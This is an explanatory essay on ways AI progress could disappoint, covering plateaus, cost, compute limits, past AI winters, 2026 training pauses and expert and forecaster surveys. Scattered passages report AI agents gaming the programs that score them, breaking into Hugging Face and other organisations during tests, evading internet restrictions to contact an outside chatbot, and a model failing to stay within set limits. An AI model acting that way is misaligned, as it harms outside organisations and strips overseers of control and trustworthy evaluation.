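AI could disappoint in four ways. The best systems could stop improving, or they could keep improving but cost too much to use reliably. Governments or AI companies could halt development. Or AI could become very capable while firms and public services take decades to use it well. Rising test scores are evidence that the best systems are still improving, but they are weak evidence about cost, politics or adoption.

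### A plateau in what AI can do

OECD researchers have written four scenarios for AI in 2030. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) present the full version in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They treat all four as plausible and give no probabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also include the scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

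| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like 2025: quick at some tasks that take people hours, but needs detailed prompts and checking | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks of hours or days | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
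| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, though robots mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

AI progress could stall if larger training runs bring smaller gains. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it marketed as its largest model, and charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's. Users still preferred an updated GPT-4o, and OpenAI later discontinued GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 scored higher on a range of tests, and many users may never ask for the difficult mathematics or code where newer models improve most.

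Companies could also run short of training data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text, and companies already train on nearly that much. AI can generate more data, but this works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

In the stall scenario by Hobbs and colleagues, AI in mid-2030 can complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR calls this task length the AI's 50 percent time horizon. GPT-5 had already reached 217 minutes in 2025, so the scenario allowed for hardly any further progress. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the OECD paper, at about 12 hours, which is about three times the scenario's level for 2030.

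Other measurements have also risen quickly. The table uses METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The last row comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games that people can solve.

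| Measure | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | 3.6 hours (August 2025) | At least 16 hours (March 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

Two of these comparisons are imperfect, but neither problem could explain increases of this size. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of its problems, so the two mathematics scores come from slightly different sets of problems. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rises from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when software manages the model's memory using a method OpenAI designed. The Epoch index, which combines many tests, rose by 17 points in 13 months, slightly faster than its recent trend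 of 14 or 15 points a year, so progress did not plateau in 2025.

### What a saturated test can show

Many older arguments for a plateau relied on the claim that AI could not learn a particular skill, such as solving unfamiliar puzzles or research-level mathematics problems. A high score on a fair test refutes such a claim, but it does not show that progress will continue, because a test that the best models have nearly mastered, like MMLU, leaves little room to measure further gains. Similarly, METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks can't measure them well.

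The shape of a growth curve doesn't reliably show where it will level off. *Making AI Inevitable* reports that the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. In the United States, internet use is now about 92 percent. The paper's model, in which progress stagnates when bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, is also hard to apply because nobody has measured either rate for AI. The paper does cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Research effort would have to grow by about 5.5 percent a year to offset that decline, which is difficult but possible.

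A shortage of good tests could slow AI progress. Companies improve AI by training it on automatic scores, and Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to score general ability reliably once it exceeds the human level. A system may then learn to exploit the scorer instead of getting better at the task. In the Plateau scenario from CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI agents game the programs that check their work. In a similar real case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

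### Whether progress could stop at human level

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Even if no single system became better than a person, a company could run millions of copies that work quickly and share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at the usual rate now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes decades, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months.

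More copies of an AI would help most with work that divides into parts, but might not help with a problem that needs a new idea. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the possibility that AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could arrive at general relativity. A million copies of it would all lack the same concepts, though they could still do much other work better than people.

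The argument also does not rule out a stall below human level. Aircraft stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. No comparable barrier is known at the level of human intelligence, but current methods could have their own limit above or below it. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI might reach such a limit by the end of the decade.

### When reliable AI stays too expensive

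Reliable AI could cost too much for most jobs, as Aaronson and Barak warn, but prices for a fixed level of performance have so far fallen. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of the fall since 2023 in the price of reaching a given test score, one by a factor of 5 to 10 a year and the other by a factor of 13. On ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation estimated in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle to score 88 percent. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent at 52 cents per puzzle.

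A firm pays for finished work, which can cost much more than the AI's output. For example, each attempt at a task might cost $2 in AI fees and another $30 for a person's time to check it.

| | Attempts that succeed | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | $64 |
| AI fees fall tenfold | 50% | $60.40 |
| AI becomes more reliable | 90% | About $36 |

Cheaper AI hardly helps here, while more reliable AI nearly halves the cost. Reliability has also been AI's main weakness. GPT-5 could complete 217-minute software tasks half of the time, but it reached an 80 percent success rate only on 26-minute tasks.

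Evidence about the cost of real tasks is harder to interpret, including the steep rise in AI cost per pull request at the company He and colleagues studied. Developers may have switched to stronger models or let agents work longer on each change. If the AI also took over work that people used to do, the total cost of a change could have fallen even as spending on AI rose. The ARC figures avoid this problem because the puzzles stayed the same, but they don't include the cost of paying engineers to check the AI's work.

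Competition could keep the best AI expensive even as older models get cheap. If attackers can afford better hacking tools, a bank has to buy better defences, and last year's model may not be good enough. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop today's AI abilities from spreading, but it could restrict the newest ones to uses that bring in a lot of money.

### Limits on power, chips and money

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010, while a dollar buys only about 30 percent more computing performance each year. As a result, Hobbs and colleagues report, the cost of compute for a leading model grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $86 billion in five years.

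Electricity may start to limit AI training around 2030, when the largest run could need about 6 gigawatts. That is almost a third of what all American data centres use today, but only a little over 1 percent of the country's average electricity use. Companies can spread a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, so that no local grid has to supply it all. Bengio and colleagues think the United States is building enough capacity that power won't stop growth before the end of the decade.

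They draw a similar conclusion about chips. At the recent rate of growth, a training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did, and chip production might allow 100,000 times as much. But a new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so a shortage can last. Memory is one weak point, because processors are idle until data reaches them, and the problem gets worse as models grow. In December 2025 Micron, one of the few large makers of memory chips, announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply bigger, faster-growing customers. Such shortages are more likely to delay progress than end it, because new factories should eventually relieve them.

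All these estimates assume that investors will keep funding AI development. Investors might stop if customers don't value the improvements enough, even if the models are still getting better.

### The AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in periods researchers call AI winters. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the money for it disappeared. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI methods that worked on small problems broke down on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Britain then cut most of its AI research. Around the same time, the American Congress told the military to pay only for research with a direct military use, which hurt open-ended work on AI.

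The second winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. The systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Many ran on special computers called Lisp machines, whose market collapsed in 1987 when cheaper general-purpose computers became good enough. The American military cut its spending on AI soon afterwards, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals.

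The Lisp machine makers failed because computing got better and cheaper. Today's owners of expensive data centres could be in the same position if small models became good enough for most customers. AI could then keep improving during a crash, at least until the lack of money slowed research.

Today's AI companies have far more paying customers than those of the 1980s, but investors have also staked far more on them. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, model how heavy investment can lead to booms and busts:

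Change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

Change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand/u) − α × supply × demand

Change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Here b is how much supply a unit of investment creates, d is how fast supply wears out, and c is how fast investment declines. Unmet demand grows at rate r towards a ceiling, u, until supply meets it, and α measures how readily supply is matched with demand. High unmet demand attracts investment, but the new supply arrives later. When it meets the demand, investment falls, and supply shrinks until unmet demand grows again.

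If all the constants except b equal 1, this market settles down when b is between 1 and about 5.4. Above that, it keeps swinging between boom and bust. When Roman and Bertolotti link several technologies so that each one's growth stimulates the others, the swings can become chaotic. They compare their results with sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible whose market boomed and crashed. They have not estimated the constants for AI, so the model describes how a new winter could happen but is not evidence that one is likely.

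### What stopped nuclear power

Aaronson and Barak compare an AI fizzle to nuclear power, and ask whether politics could stop AI in the same way. The industry's history only partly supports the idea that politics stopped nuclear power. American reactor orders collapsed after 1973, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and reactors were taking longer and costing more to build. Utilities later cancelled the reactors they had ordered after 1973.

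Safety rules contributed to the rising costs, so politics and economics are hard to separate. But in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. They also found that later plants of the same design tended to cost more than the first.

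Politics can stop a technology that works, as happened with nuclear power in Germany. The country closed its last working reactors in 2023, after decades of public opposition. Neighbouring France responded to the oil crisis of 1973 by building dozens of reactors, which now supply about two-thirds of its electricity.

AI would be harder to stop this way. A country that gives up reactors can get the same electricity from coal, gas or wind, but one that gives up advanced AI may have no substitute. AI also gets cheaper with experience, unlike reactors in the United States. Genewein and colleagues expect economic and military competition to discourage any slowdown, although a serious accident could still make further development politically impossible. Like reactors, the largest AI projects are hard to hide, because their sites draw gigawatts of power, so governments could monitor them if they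 agreed to.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have already paused some of their own work for safety reasons. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

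In September, OpenAI went further and paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as any testing or use of them that involved tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) instead links it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

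OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model* (2026).

These decisions show that safety problems can delay a leading company even without a law. But the delays known to have ended were short. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute estimate, a two-week delay leaves them about 8 percent shorter than they would otherwise have been, while a year's delay would leave them one-eighth as long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run.

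A longer halt would probably need agreement between companies and between countries. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that progress should be paced. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

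Pauses also make progress harder to measure from outside. If a company trains a better model but keeps it private, public test scores may level off even though the technology is still improving. A chart of released models alone can't distinguish this from a technical plateau.

### AI as a normal technology

In Slow Burn, one of the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that disruption could be slow even if AI improves quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own limits, and better models mainly speed up the first two.

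Narayanan and Kapoor draw their examples largely from work where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After that, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool for longer, even if it looks impressive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic effects of AI to take decades, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

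They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The results of the 2025 Metaculus Cup were consistent with the forecasting prediction. The persuasion prediction looks weaker, since AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little, and many donors would not consider it against their interests.

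The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption is already fast, even in strictly regulated professions. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system while its doctors consult a chatbot on their own. This is a good objection to the idea that formal rules control how quickly people start using AI, but a weaker one to the claim that reorganising work takes decades, because doctors can consult a chatbot without changing how their work is organised.

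A greater problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that the most dramatic scenarios don't need wide adoption. In a scenario like *AI 2027*, hospitals could still be testing last year's model when superintelligence arrived. Slow adoption would limit AI's effects only if AI research were also slowed by things like long experiments or human review.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that a "normal" technology can be important, as electricity and the internet were, so the future they describe is not necessarily one in which AI disappoints. Later that year, they and members of the AI Futures Project published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also both expected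 AI to reach the top scores on most existing tests before long, so the test results of 2026 don't favour either side. Better evidence would be how AI performs in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can check the answer quickly.

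## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Aaronson and Barak did not say how likely each of their five worlds was, but users of two forecasting websites have estimated the probabilities. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks people to predict which world will exist at the start of 2050. By October 2025, 245 people had together given Futurama a 29.9 percent chance, AI-Dystopia 26.3 percent and Singularia 18.3 percent. So they thought AI would most likely bring a revolution but remain a tool, and they were almost evenly split over whether that would go well. The question does not include human deskilling as an option.

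Manifold, a website where people bet play money, lists the same outcomes in two markets, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?* The table shows the second market's figures at three different times, next to the July 2025 figures from Metaculus for all five worlds.

| | People | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
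| Metaculus | 230 | 12% | 27% | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| Manifold, first market | 77 | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% |
| Manifold, second market | 51 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| Manifold, second market | 55 | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| Manifold, second market | 69 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% |

In the second market, the probability of AI-Fizzle fell from 20 percent to under 1 percent while four more people joined and traders bet a total of 351 units of play money. One or two traders could have caused the whole drop.

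Traders in either market gain little from being accurate, because Manifold won't settle them until 2150. Suppose a trader in 2026 knows that a world priced at 40 percent has a 60 percent chance. A bet of 40 would pay back 60 on average, but a gain of 50 percent over 124 years is only about 0.3 percent a year. She would not live to collect it, and she could do better by betting on next month's election. If Paperclipalypse came true, nobody would be left to collect, so its price can only reflect people's opinions or their hopes of selling to someone else for more.

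The second market's creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own prices as a guide when settling it, so an answer could win partly because it was popular. Metaculus will settle its question a century earlier, in 2050, which helps, but that may be too early to tell which world has arrived.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and members of the public. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, 24 percent to agriculture's and 11 percent to the rise of humans. The remaining 30 percent is for an impact smaller than electricity's, which is roughly a fizzle. For superforecasters, the remainder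 is about 35 percent. Both figures are much higher than the 12 percent for AI-Fizzle on Metaculus, partly because the survey's deadline is ten years earlier.

Experts and superforecasters both expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier. They gave their forecasts on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

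### Dates for human-level AI

Researchers have surveyed experts about human-level AI for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a survey from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050.

Ten years later, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. But they put the date for a 50% chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable much later, at 2116.

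These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, they can do every job. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the difference, since respondents were estimating when occupations could be automated, not when firms would do it. The task question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which the group mostly reused in 2023, includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Others may have pictured a particular worker when they read "occupation", such as a nurse they know, and found it harder to imagine a machine in her place.

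Opinions also changed quickly. The expected date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the date for occupations was 48 years earlier. The two surveys were only fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT came out between them.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a narrower definition of AGI that leaves out physical work. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they would reach that agreement if they did.

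The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive this century and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that it will arrive by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, with 2047 as the median year if it arrives. Including the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and it doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

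According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an earlier report on the LEAP panel wrongly described one result as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panellists had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25 percent. For the AGI question, panellists did estimate a probability, but their answers still depend on what they expect the panel to think.

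### Why some forecasters now expect 2027

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over much sooner. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

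The group moved its dates again in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI that a company would rather have do its research alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

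Their main reason was a report METR had published five days before. METR concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, they had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4 percent.

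They have not settled on what was wrong with their model. Instead, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had the effect they now estimate. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher existed by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on the METR report or on Anthropic's figures about itself.

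Few outsiders can check those figures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report because that evidence could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. In September the company had reported no sustained doubling in its pace.

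In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He agrees that forecasters should expect AI sooner but suspects that many are making up for having ignored earlier evidence. He also worries that people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

The table compares what each group was predicting.

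| Who, and when | What AI must be able to do | Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Outperform most professionals at mental work, at a limited cost | AGI arrives before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
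| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | All AI research, without people | No deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | All white-collar work | No deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

Some of these gaps arise because the forecasts define their milestones differently. AI could replace AI researchers years before it replaced nurses, so a forecast of 2027 for research doesn't contradict one of 2116 for every occupation. The expert panel also counts only products on sale, so an AI that a company used only for its own research would not qualify.

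But definitions can't explain the gap of two decades or more between the expert panel's and the AI Futures Project's dates for white-collar work. The AI Futures Project requires more ability, since its AI must beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Rules about price and availability might delay the panel's date by a few years. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and some members would probably give earlier dates now. The rest of the gap reflects a real disagreement, largely about whether AI research will keep accelerating.

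In August Lifland and colleagues clarified that the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so these forecasts are also not predictions of what will actually happen. The group called for a pause in November. After the pauses of 2026, a slowdown is a real possibility. If there were a 55 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 with no slowdown, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance would be 0.55 × 0.7, or about 39 percent.

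### What people expect to happen to human abilities

Elon University asked technology experts how AI would change twelve human capacities by 2035 and published 301 responses in April 2025. The experts expected mostly harm to nine of these capacities, including confidence in one's own abilities and the willingness to think deeply about complex ideas. They expected mostly gains in creativity, in curiosity and learning, and in decision-making and problem-solving. The university did not choose the experts at random, so the results may not represent experts in general.

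Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on creative thinking than on problem-solving. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 U.S. adults in June 2025, 53 percent thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16 percent thought it would make them better. On problem-solving, 38 percent expected people to get worse and 29 percent expected them to get better.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel similar questions about the next 20 years in the United States.

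| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Most experts (58.3 percent) expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9 percent of the public. Another 39 percent of the public expected them to get worse.

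These answers are weaker evidence about deskilling than they seem, because someone might get better at solving problems with AI and worse at solving them alone. The Turkish students who practised with GPT Base did both. A respondent who expected widespread deskilling could therefore truthfully answer "better". Pollsters could resolve this by asking separately how well people will solve problems with AI and without it.

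Experts' forecasts about hiring are more directly relevant to never-skilling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, panellists predicted the share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies who would have a year of experience or less. That share was 15 percent in both 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to 7 percent. The median expert expected it to be 7.8 percent at the end of 2040, and the median superforecaster expected 10 percent. If they are right, these companies will offer beginners few places to learn the work for another fourteen years. Some panellists blamed AI, and others the wider economy.

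### Which forecasters have a good record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and it has since scored the first 38 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

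| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four errors are less damning than four independent ones would be, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have been wrong about all four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that recent trends would continue.

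Experts have kept underestimating AI since then. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent. The institute took this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but noted that the problems change over time and that AI might score lower on later sets.

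In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey ended, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Experts expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. If task length doubles every four months, it would rise from 3.1 to eight hours in less than six months. All three groups seem to have expected a sharp slowdown or distrusted the trend.

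The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 in *AI 2027*, but it also did not foresee the acceleration that METR reported in November. Forecasters may overcorrect for the latest surprise, so the group's new dates could be too early even if its old ones were too late.

Accuracy about test scores may also be a poor guide to accuracy on social questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews the predictions for 2025 made in an earlier survey. Participants as a group were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public. Lifland and colleagues made the same mistake about the public and call it their biggest predictive error, though they now doubt that the poll they used was a good measure.

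Participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI's test scores overestimated progress in green technology, which depends on companies building expensive equipment. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Forecasts about robots or data centres could be too optimistic in the same way. People who did well on the tournament's short-term questions did not share a consistent view of the risk of human extinction, so its results don't show whose long-term fears to believe.

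Some of the predictions for 2030 are more relevant to the dispute about the three futures. They include how many people in OECD countries will be working or looking for work, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would say this, and experts gave a 9 percent chance.
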